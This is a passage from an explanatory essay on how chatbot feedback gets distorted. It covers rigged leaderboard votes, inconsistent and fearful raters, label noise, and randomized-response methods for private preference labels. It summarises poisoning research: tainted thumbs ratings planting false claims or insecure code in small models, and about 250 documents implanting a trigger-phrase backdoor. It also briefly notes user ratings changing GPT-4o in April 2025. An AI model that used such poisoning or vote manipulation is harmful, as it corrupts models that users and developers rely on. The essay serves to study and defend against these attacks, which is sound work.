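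The AI company Cohere, which led the study, also had a stake in the findings because, as The Decoder notes, it may have lost out under the practices the study criticised. LMArena's operators said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the advantage of picking the best version disappears quickly as new votes arrive. They promised to state explicitly that every company may test several versions, and to mark clearly which models they had retired.

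### How the operators defend the votes

Huang and colleagues warned the site about false voting in August 2024, several months before they published, and worked with its developers on a response. Their paper includes a note from the operators, who as of January 2025 were "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate the ranking. The note doesn't rule out an attempt that nobody noticed, and it predates much of the betting.

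The site already had bot protection, limits on each visitor's activity and checks for unusual voting patterns, and it was adding a login and further tests for automated visitors. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost only about $440 without these defences. They thought the defences would make an attack much more expensive, but did not expect them to stop a rich attacker, who could hire many people to vote.

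Earlier defences had gaps. In October 2024 Zhao and colleagues got automated votes past the live site's bot checks. They recorded only ties, to avoid favouring any model, so the test showed that a bot could vote but not that it could change the ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record. Under a strict version of this filter, a manipulated model still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the mildest version. The filter would also discard honest votes for a weak model that had given a good answer.

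Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each kind of question equal weight, so that a flood of questions in one language counts for less. They also tested a formula that puts less weight on wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest gain from entering extra models from 15 places to eight, but did not reduce the average gain, which rose slightly from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Requiring a login is probably the most effective of these measures, because each false identity then takes money or effort to set up. But Huang and colleagues point out that people may use the site differently once they no longer feel anonymous. Nobody has measured whether the login changed what Arena's visitors ask or how they vote.

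### From votes to training data

False votes matter for training only if somebody trains on them, and Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have used data from open voting sites to train and test reward models. The operators have published several sets of votes, including the sets of about 55,000 and 100,000 used in the studies above. If a bettor picked an answer only because of which company made it, training on that vote will fit the reward model to features of the text instead, and the model may learn to favour that company's style.

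The big companies also get votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI and Google together received more than 39% of all Arena data. In one of its experiments, a model whose training mix was 70% Arena data beat its baseline by 112% on ArenaHard, an automatic test that its makers check against Arena's rankings. Companies that want to rank well therefore have a strong reason to train on this data, but they do not say how much of it goes into their current models.

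Votes can also influence a model without entering its training set. Arena sells AI companies detailed analyses of their models based on visitors' feedback, which the companies can use to decide what to improve. In LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, the operators told visitors that each vote "has shaped real-world AI performance and development". This is promotional writing, but if it is roughly right, a rigged vote can affect a product the cheat never meant to influence. Fleisig and colleagues add that reusing questions chosen to favour one model can distort evaluations of new models.

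### Campaigners and users who want different rules

A political campaign or an advertiser could organise supporters to reward the chatbot answers it likes. None of the studies of false ratings reports an organised attempt to do this through a chatbot's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. That does little to show that none has happened, because only the company that runs the chatbot would see most of the evidence, and it has little reason to publish it. The closest test is the simulated campaign by book readers.

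Campaigners can also influence chatbots by publishing web pages, which is faster and more certain to pay off than gaming ratings, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a website designed to influence what chatbots tell people about the US election. One man built the site with AI and controls it. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. A citation doesn't prove that the site changed the substance of an answer, but no rating campaign is known to have come close to this reach.

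Other users want a chatbot to follow different rules. Someone who dislikes refusals might reward every unsafe answer, and someone who finds the chatbot too permissive might report harmless answers as offensive. The BlenderBot data are consistent with both. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers judged that 19% of the messages users liked were bad, and that half of the messages users reported as inappropriate were good. But crowdworkers also rejected 44% of the reports in standard conversations, so most of the disagreement probably came from different ideas of what is inappropriate.

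It is especially hard to tell whether someone who marks down a refusal is gaming the ratings, because they may simply have wanted an answer. Such a rating is honest even if the refusal was justified and the rater would like fewer refusals. A user who wants a forbidden answer will also usually try to persuade the chatbot to give it rather than wait for a new model. An experiment has shown that one persistent user can change a model through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, but BlenderBot's rating totals give no clear sign that its users were trying to do so.

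## How much of the feedback is distorted, and how much does it take to matter?

Nobody has measured what share of chatbot feedback is dishonest, and nobody could work it out from the ratings alone. Researchers have shown that recruited raters often contradict themselves when they judge similar material twice, but this is a sign of unsettled views rather than dishonesty.

The evidence is better on how much distortion it takes to do damage. False ratings matter far more when they all err in the same direction, and more on questions where raters are closely divided. In laboratory tests, a few hundred tainted ratings were enough to make a small model accept a false claim, though the effect was much weaker under some conditions.

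### Why the ratings do not reveal the share

Different amounts of distortion can produce the same recorded votes. Suppose 54% of raters choose answer A over answer B. All the raters may be honest. Or 60% may prefer A, but a tenth of raters always choose B because it looks safer, whichever they prefer. The other nine tenths vote honestly, so A gets 0.9 × 60% = 54%. Or opinion may be evenly split, but 8% of raters always choose A (0.92 × 50% + 8% = 54%).

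Statisticians call this an identification problem. If p is the honest support for A and m is the share of raters who always choose B, then

recorded support for A = (1 − m) × p

The company needs to know both p and m, but it observes only the 54%. Collecting a million more votes would make that figure more precise but leave p and m as uncertain as before.

Outside information can narrow the range. If the company knew that no more than 10% of its raters ignored their own opinion, a recorded 54% would mean that honest support for A lay between 49% and 60%. Even then, it could not be sure which answer most people preferred. To find out, it would need evidence besides the votes, such as the same people's answers when asked the same question more privately.

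### Careless raters and one-sided raters

Suppose 60% of raters honestly prefer A to B. The table shows what happens when some of them click at random, and when the same number always choose B. The score gap is the difference between A's and B's Bradley–Terry scores.

| Share of raters who ignore their opinion | A's votes if they click at random | Score gap | A's votes if they always choose B | Score gap |
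|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.36 | 54% | 0.16 |
| One sixth | 58.3% | 0.34 | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 58% | 0.32 | 48% | −0.08 |
| 30% | 57% | 0.28 | 42% | −0.32 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 30% | −0.85 |

Random clicking shrinks A's lead but never reverses it, because random clicks split evenly between A and B. Raters who always choose B reverse the result once they make up more than one sixth of all raters. At that point only a tenth of all votes are false, since 40% of these raters would have picked B anyway.

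Raters who always choose the minority answer can overturn a majority once their share of all raters exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the majority's share among the other raters. That threshold is about 7% for a 54% majority and 37.5% for an 80% majority. The biases in opinion surveys are mostly under ten points, which would not quite reverse a 60–40 split but could easily reverse a narrower one. Raters are likely to be closely divided on politics and on what counts as harmful, and they also have the most reason to misreport their views on these subjects.

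These figures assume many votes on each pair of answers. If only five people vote, all honestly, B still wins about 32% of the time by chance. Reward models often have just one or two judgments per pair and depend on similar pairs to average out the errors, so more data does help correct for careless votes.

In practice, careless raters don't always choose at random, either. A rater who always clicks the answer on the left does little harm if the company shuffles the positions, but one who always clicks the longer answer is one-sided in the table's sense and teaches the model to be wordy.

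### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues have come closest to auditing this kind of data. In two datasets, they looked for people who had given similar material different scores. In PRISM, people scored a chatbot's replies during conversations. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the other dataset, in which 100 people recruited online each rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were. Both datasets use scales that run up to 100, and Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

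By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Both figures include differences that a careful rater might have intended. The researchers matched the PRISM pairs by prompt, and the chatbot had also given the same reply in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of requests differed in ways that should affect the score, such as how graphic a description of animal cruelty the user wanted.

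After allowing for such differences, the researchers classed 12% of the PluriHarms pairs as strongly inconsistent. When two requests differed only in wording, 17% of the paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers also examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to an identical reply from the same model. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled preference. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers picked these cases because they were inconsistent, so 25 out of 44 is not the share of non-attitudes across PRISM.

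Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found another sign that raters aren't firmly committed to their choices. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants didn't object in 91% of these trials, and many defended the reply they had rejected. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The swap also came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choice was wrong.

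### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Inconsistency matters more when inconsistent raters also give different scores on average. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored the requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests.

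That figure comes from simulated panels of five raters, and it probably overestimates the effect of filtering. The paper's appendix lists 17 reversed verdicts out of 150 requests (11%) for panels of only the more consistent raters, and 11 reversed verdicts for panels of only the less consistent ones. The headline figure may combine the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, or it may refer to a smaller set of requests.

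PluriHarms also contains unusually many borderline cases. Its designers aimed to draw 64% of the requests from the middle three of 11 levels of harm, where a small shift in the average can reverse a verdict. The same filter would presumably reverse fewer verdicts in ordinary training data.

The researchers' measure of inconsistency may also favour strict raters. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests. But the requests within a theme range from innocent to dangerous. A rater who distinguishes carefully between them will give varied scores and may look inconsistent, while one who gives everything about self-harm a 95 will look reliable. Filtering therefore changes the verdicts without necessarily making them better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

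This audit provides little evidence about fear or strategy. A rater who scores the same greeting at 10 and later at 100 has nothing to gain from either score. Raters who misreport consistently, such as a nervous rater who condemns every risky request, would pass the filter.

Filtering out inconsistent raters could even increase the share of dishonest ones. Suppose that ten of 100 raters always choose B whatever they think, and the company removes 40 honest but inconsistent raters. The dishonest share rises from 10% to 17%, just enough to cancel a 60–40 majority for A among the remaining honest raters.

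### What agreement and noise figures can tell us

Raters of chatbot answers and similar texts typically agree about three quarters of the time. The figure was 73% for OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 76% for summaries, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives 77% for researchers and paid labellers in early work on summaries. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house experts and outside raters judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, and in the remaining cases one group called a tie.

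Agreement is much lower in some datasets. Wu's participants agreed only 56% of the time with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot replies, and random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports agreement scores of 0.27 and 0.39 for two other datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

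Raters can disagree because some are wrong or because their opinions differ, so an error rate can't be calculated from disagreement alone. Suppose every rater independently picks the better answer with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 73% implies that p is about 0.84 and each rater is wrong 16% of the time. But agreement would also be 73% if nobody made mistakes and opinion was split 84–16 on every pair. Dishonesty can even raise agreement, as it does when raters earn a bonus for matching their colleagues.

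Software estimates of label noise have a similar weakness. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that don't fit the patterns in the rest of the data.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
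| UltraFeedback | AI models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand, and it is hard to believe that nearly half the labels in SHP are mistakes. More likely, some labels are hard to predict from the text. Pan and colleagues' method scores each answer separately, but HH-RLHF records which of two answers won. If Cleanlab also scored the answers one at a time, it could flag an accurate label, because an average answer beats a bad one but loses to a good one.

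Distortion could be widespread even if the figure is low. If nearly all raters avoid endorsing frank answers about their government, that caution becomes the normal pattern in the data, and the program would be more likely to flag the few honest raters who endorsed such an answer than the cautious ones.

### How false labels change a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the winner and loser in some comparisons, to measure how much damage false labels do. The typical gap between the scores of good and bad answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped in a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were swapped in one with two billion. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a similar result. If 60% of voters prefer one answer to another, swapping about a quarter of the votes at random halves the score gap between the two.

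A developer could easily overlook the damage. The usual check on a reward model is how often it picks the preferred answer in comparisons it hasn't seen. With 10% of the labels swapped, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. In an extreme test with half the labels swapped, using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than choosing at random, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores the damaged model gave its chosen answers still rose as it had more to choose from, so it appeared to be working.

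It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is worrying because misreports are probably most common when two answers seem almost equally good, since a nervous rater then gives up little by choosing the safer one.

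Someone who deliberately chooses which labels to falsify can do more harm with fewer false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) summarises two earlier papers. One proves that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a great many, and the other describes attacks that need only a small number of well-chosen changes to existing labels. Ordinary users can only add ratings, because changing other people's would take access to the data, for example at the vendor that collects it.

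### What one user's ratings can do

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can change which facts a model asserts as well as its tone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a simulation with two open seven-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, and mainly reports results for Zephyr.

The standard test trained the model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them tainted. In one version, the attacker had privileged access and could write the training examples directly. In the others, the attacker was an ordinary user who could only type prompts and rate the model's replies. The table shows how often the trained model gave the answer the attacker wanted. Most of the tests used KTO, which trains a model on approving and disapproving ratings. The last used DPO, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

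| Attacker's access and aim | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged: a false claim about an invented thing | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary user: a false claim about an invented thing | 51–65% | No effect |
| Ordinary user: false financial news | 81% | No effect |
| Ordinary user: insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |
| Ordinary user, DPO: a false claim about an invented thing | 11% | 5% |

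Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about an invented thing only 5% of the time. The attack hardly changed the model's general ability, so ordinary tests would not have revealed it. With privileged access, for example, the model's score on a short general-knowledge test fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

The multiple-choice results are less alarming than they sound. Each question had two options, so a model that picks the false one 51% of the time may be choosing at random rather than have learned the false claim. The model also chose the false financial news 34% of the time at the start, because small models often guess at such questions.

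On open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, the model usually went back to its original answer. When Hillel and colleagues raised the number of tainted ratings to 5,000 of 10,000, the model repeated the false claim about an invented thing in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was the exception. The researchers suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it something new.

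At 11%, the DPO results are far below the others' 51–65%, though Hillel and colleagues describe them as comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also reports a limited effect with DPO. Tainting 10% of the preference pairs produced the attacker's desired behaviour 30% of the time in one small model and 7% in another. The training method therefore seems to matter a great deal, and outsiders rarely know which one a company applies to its users' ratings.

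### Does the number or the share of bad examples matter?

In Hillel and colleagues' standard test, 200 tainted ratings made up a tenth of the data. The same number would have been 0.13% of the more than 155,000 pieces of feedback that Meta's BlenderBot 3 collected. A single user of a large service is harmless if the effect of tainted ratings depends on their share of the data, but the size of the service offers little protection if it depends on their number.

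Hillel and colleagues found that the number of tainted ratings mattered more than their share of the data. A hundred tainted ratings had a measurable effect on the financial questions, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when 10,000 ordinary examples outnumbered the tainted ones about a hundred to one.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same with much larger datasets. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a secret trigger phrase appeared. A hundred bad documents were too few, but about 250 were enough for every model, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of bad examples was also what mattered most when they fine-tuned existing models on between 1,000 and 100,000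 clean examples. The bad examples were texts to imitate, not ratings, so the result applies to human feedback only by analogy.

Other researchers have found that the share of bad examples matters. The experiments for *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tried to give a model a hidden fondness for a chosen subject, and 2,000 bad examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. *PoisonBench* (2024), which tested preference data directly, reports that the effect grew steadily as the bad share rose from 0.01% to 5%. That result doesn't show whether the share or the number matters, because increasing the share within one dataset also increases the number.

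These findings may be compatible if false ratings are offset mainly by honest ratings on the same subject. Nothing in the clean data contradicts a secret trigger phrase, so adding more of it barely helps. Hillel and colleagues explain their own result similarly, suggesting that ordinary feedback is too unrelated to the false claim to cancel it. But on a popular question, thousands of honest votes directly offset the false ones.

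If this is right, the effect of distorted ratings depends on their share of the ratings on a particular subject. Suppose a company has a million ratings, of which 300 concern one minor political dispute. If 60 of those come from people who always choose B, they are 20% of the votes on that dispute, enough to turn an honest 60–40 majority for A into a 52–48 majority for B. Yet they are only 0.006% of all the company's ratings. Subjects with few ratings would then be the easiest to distort, either by a small campaign or by a few nervous people giving the safe answer.

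### From small models to real chatbots

The models that Hillel and colleagues tested had seven billion parameters, and Wu's had at most two billion. Today's leading chatbots are far larger, and it is unclear whether larger models are easier or harder to influence. Wu's larger reward model withstood more false labels than the smaller one. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted biased claims in the text that models first learn from, then trained the models to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while those with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. But Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger models more susceptible to bad data, and other work that found hidden behaviours more likely to persist in them.

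In real training, companies may also filter ratings, limit how much each account contributes and combine users' feedback with judgments from paid raters. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour, but they did not test whether the behaviour would survive the full safety training a commercial chatbot receives.

However, these experiments mostly tested deliberate attacks by one person. Fear and the wish for approval could affect many raters at once, without any of them planning it, and their misreports would reach the company through its most trusted source of data. Filters for unusual accounts would miss these misreports because they would come from ordinary accounts. Ordinary users' ratings probably helped change GPT-4o in April 2025, although those ratings were apparently sincere.

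### What researchers have measured so far

In the table, "Empty" means that there is no known measurement from chatbot feedback for that combination. Anything after "Empty" comes from a setting other than chatbot feedback.

| Type of feedback | Fear of being watched | Wish for approval | Steering for one's own benefit | Influencing or harming others | Carelessness and unsettled views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
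| Paid or recruited raters' judgments | Empty | Empty. Opinion surveys: usually under ten points | Empty | Simulated label swaps only | Agreement mostly 70–77%; 12% of PluriHarms pairs strongly inconsistent |
| Users' thumbs ratings | Empty | Empty. Desktop computers: no politeness effect in the latest test | Empty. Music players: more ratings when listeners think they count | BlenderBot 3: 19% of the messages trolls liked were bad, against 8% for other users; laboratory attacks on small models | Empty |
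| Votes on public ranking sites | Empty | Empty | Simulations only; no proven case | Simulations only; no proven case | Simulations only; real share unknown |
| What users type or do next | Interviews: 15 of 18 people withheld details; effect on training unknown | Empty | Empty. Recommender systems: about half to two thirds of users report it | BlenderBot 3: 23% of human messages in adversarial conversations were inappropriate | Empty |

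## Can randomized response produce honest ratings?

Randomized response adds chance to each answer, so that a single answer doesn't reveal what the person thinks. It could help raters who fear the consequences of an honest choice, but it doesn't stop people from rating strategically. In one survey test, its estimate came within a few percentage points of the official result of a sensitive referendum, but in several others it was no more accurate than asking directly, partly because people misunderstood the instructions or ignored them.

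All of these tests involved surveys, not chatbot feedback. But the same mathematics applies to a choice between two chatbot answers, and software can do the part that survey respondents tend to get wrong.

### Warner's spinner

Interviewers traditionally dealt with evasive answers by trying to win people's confidence. In 1965, Warner suggested in *Randomized Response* that interviewers ask people to reveal less. Each person gets a spinner that points to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise. They spin it out of the interviewer's sight and say only whether it points to their own group. A "yes" can come from a member of A whose spinner landed on A or a member of B whose spinner landed on B.

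If π is the true share of people in group A, then

share who say yes = p × π + (1 − p) × (1 − π)

The researcher knows p and can count the yes answers, which leaves π as the only unknown:

π = (share who say yes + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.75 and 400 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimated share in group A is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 30%. As a check, if 300 people belong to group A, about 225 of them say yes, and so do about 175 of the 700 people in group B, for a total of about 400.

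This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, the estimate of 30% has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of about 3.1 points. A direct question would have a standard error of 1.4 points if everybody answered honestly. Randomized response would need about 4,600 people to be as precise. It needs more people the closer p is to 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information.

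The added random error can still be worth accepting, because a larger sample reduces it but doesn't reduce the bias from dishonest answers. In one of Warner's examples, there are 1,000 people, 60% of them in group A, and a tenth of group B falsely claim to belong to A when asked directly, so the direct question overstates group A by four percentage points. Warner compared the methods by their mean squared error, which combines bias and random error. Randomized response has a slightly lower error than the direct question if p is 0.7 and a much lower error if p is 0.9, but more than three times the error if p is 0.6.

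With p at 0.75, removing a bias of eight points would outweigh the method's extra noise in samples of more than about 120 people. For a bias of two points, the sample would have to exceed roughly 1,900. Both figures assume that the spinner makes everybody answer honestly, and Warner acknowledged that only experiments could show whether it does.

### Hiding an answer without a spinner

The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, replaces the spinner with a second question. Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, give the example of asking people whether they have ever been arrested and whether their mother's birthday falls in January, February or March. People say only whether their two answers are the same or different. The researcher doesn't know the mother's birthday, so neither reply reveals whether the person has been arrested.

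About a quarter of mothers have a birthday in those months, so p is 0.25 in Warner's formula, with "same" in place of "yes". If 70% of people say "same", the estimated share who have been arrested is (0.70 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1), or 10%. With the same number of people, this estimate has 9.3 times the variance of one from a direct question, so the survey needs 9.3 times as many people for the same precision.

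Most of the evidence on how much people distort sensitive answers came from list experiments, which hide each person's answer in a total. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes a list with three harmless statements about liking coffee, owning a pet and having travelled abroad. A random half of respondents see only these three, and the other half also see one about having used illegal drugs. Everyone reports how many statements apply to them. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.3, the difference of 0.5 means an estimated 50% have used drugs.

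This works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others and people include it honestly. The protection also disappears at the extremes, since someone who reports that all four statements apply has admitted to using drugs. Researchers therefore try to choose statements that rarely all apply to one person.

List experiments are noisy, too. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, a survey of 1,000 people produces a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points. Some researchers reduce this error by giving each person two lists and adding the sensitive statement to only one. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used this design with online research participants, who resemble paid raters. Statistical tests showed no evidence that the added statement changed how people counted the other statements. But the researchers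 could not tell whether the order of the two lists mattered, since the 95% interval for that effect ran from about −4 to +17 points.

List experiments also usually assume that everybody finds the same answer sensitive, as *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) points out. That assumption could cause trouble when people rate chatbot answers. On abortion, for example, some raters may hesitate to favour one side and some the other, depending on who they think is watching.

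### A referendum with a known result

In November 2011, voters in Mississippi rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll taken just before the election had suggested that it would pass. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used the vote to test several survey methods. They telephoned 2,655 people who, according to public records, had voted in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong. In those counties, 65.3% had voted no.

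For randomized response, people tossed a coin in private and had to answer "yes" if it landed on heads or they had voted for the amendment, and "no" otherwise. Only opponents whose coin landed on tails should say "no", so doubling the share of "no" answers gives an estimate of the opposition. Among those who answered, 31.6% said "no", which implies that about 63% had opposed the amendment.

After weighting the sample to resemble the electorate, the researchers compared each method's estimates with the official results county by county. The direct question understated the "no" vote by 23.6 points on average and the list experiment by 14.9 points, while randomized response overstated it by 4.0. About 13% of people refused the coin question, while 19% refused the direct question or said they didn't know.

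However, in a practice round, 65% of those who disclosed their coin toss said it had landed on heads, so some had probably not tossed a coin. When Rosenfeld and colleagues allowed for such people, their estimate of the "no" vote fell to 54.9%, which was about ten points too low but still much closer than the estimate from the direct question. They also knew only each county's vote total, so they could not check whether any particular person had answered honestly.

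### Cheating at dice

Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better*, found a way to test each person's honesty. In 2013 they recruited 6,505 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who played a dice game for a $2 bonus and later answered a question about whether they had reported the result honestly. The workers had already taken part in a median of 50 studies. Because they were paid and mostly experienced, they resemble the people who rate chatbot answers more closely than a sample of voters does.

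In one version of the game, workers privately predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right. About a sixth would be right by chance, so the excess of reported correct predictions showed that about 25% had cheated. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. Randomized response did no better in a version that sometimes told people to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. With the crosswise model, almost 30% of the cheaters admitted it.

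But the crosswise model also classed 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. In a second version, where workers had to roll a six and the computer recorded every roll, it misclassified 11.9% of the honest players. Because most players were honest, these errors outweighed the extra confessions. None of the indirect methods classified people more accurately overall than the direct question did.

In the second game, workers could guess that the computer had recorded their roll, and about 70% of the cheaters admitted cheating when asked directly. The rate was lower under every indirect method, although the differences could be due to chance. Höglinger and Jann suggest that the privacy of these methods may have let some people lie who would otherwise have felt obliged to confess.

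### Why a higher estimate is not always a better one

Researchers seldom know respondents' true answers, so they usually judge an indirect method by whether more people admit to something embarrassing. An older meta-analysis cited by Bursztyn and colleagues found that randomized response raised such admissions by 11 points on average, but confusion among respondents can also raise them.

People who tick boxes at random choose "same" half the time, which pulls a crosswise estimate towards 50%. If R is the share of random tickers, then

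estimate = (1 − R) × true share + R / 2

If the true share is 10% and one respondent in five ticks answers at random, the crosswise model gives an estimate of 18%. A researcher would probably conclude that the method had made people more honest. If random ticking alone caused the false confessions in the dice games, about 21 to 24% of the workers would have to have ticked at random.

Walzenbach and Hinz avoided this problem by asking residents of Konstanz, in southern Germany, about blood donation. Donating is rare but admirable, so honest answers should lower the estimate, while random ticking should raise it. When asked directly, 11.1% said they had given blood, and the crosswise estimate was 22.0%. Red Cross records suggested that the true figure was below 4%, although some residents may have donated elsewhere. People who had answered crosswise questions in earlier years did no better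 than newcomers, so practice doesn't seem to help. The researchers ran five experiments on different subjects and could not confirm in any of them that the crosswise model had reduced dishonesty.

List experiments have a similar weakness. In *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan checked surveys in New Zealand and London against official records of who had voted in 2017. The list experiments brought the estimated share of non-voters closer to the true figure, but they did not make the real non-voters more honest. In New Zealand, they misclassified 7.5% of actual voters as non-voters, compared with 0.2% for the direct question. In London, the figures were 7.9% and 1.5%.

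This casts some doubt on the list experiments that Blair and colleagues collected, in which support for authoritarian regimes was 14 points higher when people answered directly. Kuhn and Vivyan's results imply that up to about 14% of their respondents picked a number without properly counting. If true support for a regime were 80% and 14% of people chose numbers at random, a list experiment would estimate support at about 76%. The four-point gap would look like exaggerated support even if nobody had lied. So carelessness could explain some of the 14-point difference, though probably not most of it.

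The evidence against list experiments is mixed. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, asked German students and Swiss adults about things that almost none of them could have experienced, such as Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise model produced estimates as high as 15% for the share who had experienced them, while the average estimate from the list experiments did not differ significantly from zero.

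Researchers can correct for random ticking if they know how common it is. Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, add a second crosswise question to which they already know the true answer. If nobody has the trait in that question but the estimate is 10%, R must be 20%. The formula above then turns an estimate of 18% on the real question back into 10%. This assumes that people are equally careless on both questions. Asking people whether they ticked at random is less useful, and Wolter and Diekmann advise against relying on it.

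Lies are harder to correct for. *Robustness against lying of the confidence interval for a fraction of population* (2026) reports simulations in which the crosswise model's confidence intervals remained reliable when some people lied. But the simulations gave equal weight to people who falsely claim a trait out of bravado and people who deny it out of shame, whereas frightened raters would mostly lie in one direction.

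### From survey answers to preference labels

Warner also described a simpler version, in which the spinner tells people whether to make a true or a false statement about their group. A chatbot company could use this method for preference labels. The rater clicks on the answer they prefer, and software on their own device keeps the choice with probability p and reverses it otherwise. The company receives only the result.

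Label flipping doesn't require raters to toss a coin, remember a birthday or add up a list. This removes most of the mistakes that spoiled the survey results, so the high rates of false confession in those surveys are a poor guide to how well label flipping would work. But raters can still choose to click on the wrong answer.

Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A and p is 0.75. On average, the company receives 61.5 votes for A (0.75 × 73 + 0.25 × 27). If it ignored the flipping, it would estimate the gap between the two Bradley–Terry scores as 0.47 instead of 1. Warner's formula recovers the true share, because (0.615 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 is 0.73.

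A reward model learns from single comparisons, so the company has to make the same correction in its training loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let L(A) be the ordinary loss if the label says A is better, and L(B) the loss if it says B is better. For a comparison where the company received the label A, the corrected loss is

[p × L(A) − (1 − p) × L(B)] / (2p − 1)

With p at 0.75, this is 1.5 × L(A) − 0.5 × L(B). When the label is B, the two letters change places. If the rater really chose A, the company receives A three quarters of the time and B one quarter of the time, and the average is

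0.75 × [1.5 × L(A) − 0.5 × L(B)] + 0.25 × [1.5 × L(B) − 0.5 × L(A)] = L(A)

Over many comparisons, the reward model therefore learns what it would have learned from the original labels. On any single comparison, however, the negative term lowers the loss when the model is extremely confident in the label it received, even if that label is false. A large model could lower its loss by memorising the flipped labels, so the company would have to limit how closely the model fits each label. Alternatively, the company could account for the flipping in the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the model to the labels as received.

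### How much privacy, at what cost?

Computer scientists measure this kind of protection by local differential privacy. "Local" means that the randomization happens before the data reach the company. A method provides it at level ε if, for every label the company might receive,

P(label, if the rater prefers A) ≤ e^ε × P(label, if the rater prefers B)

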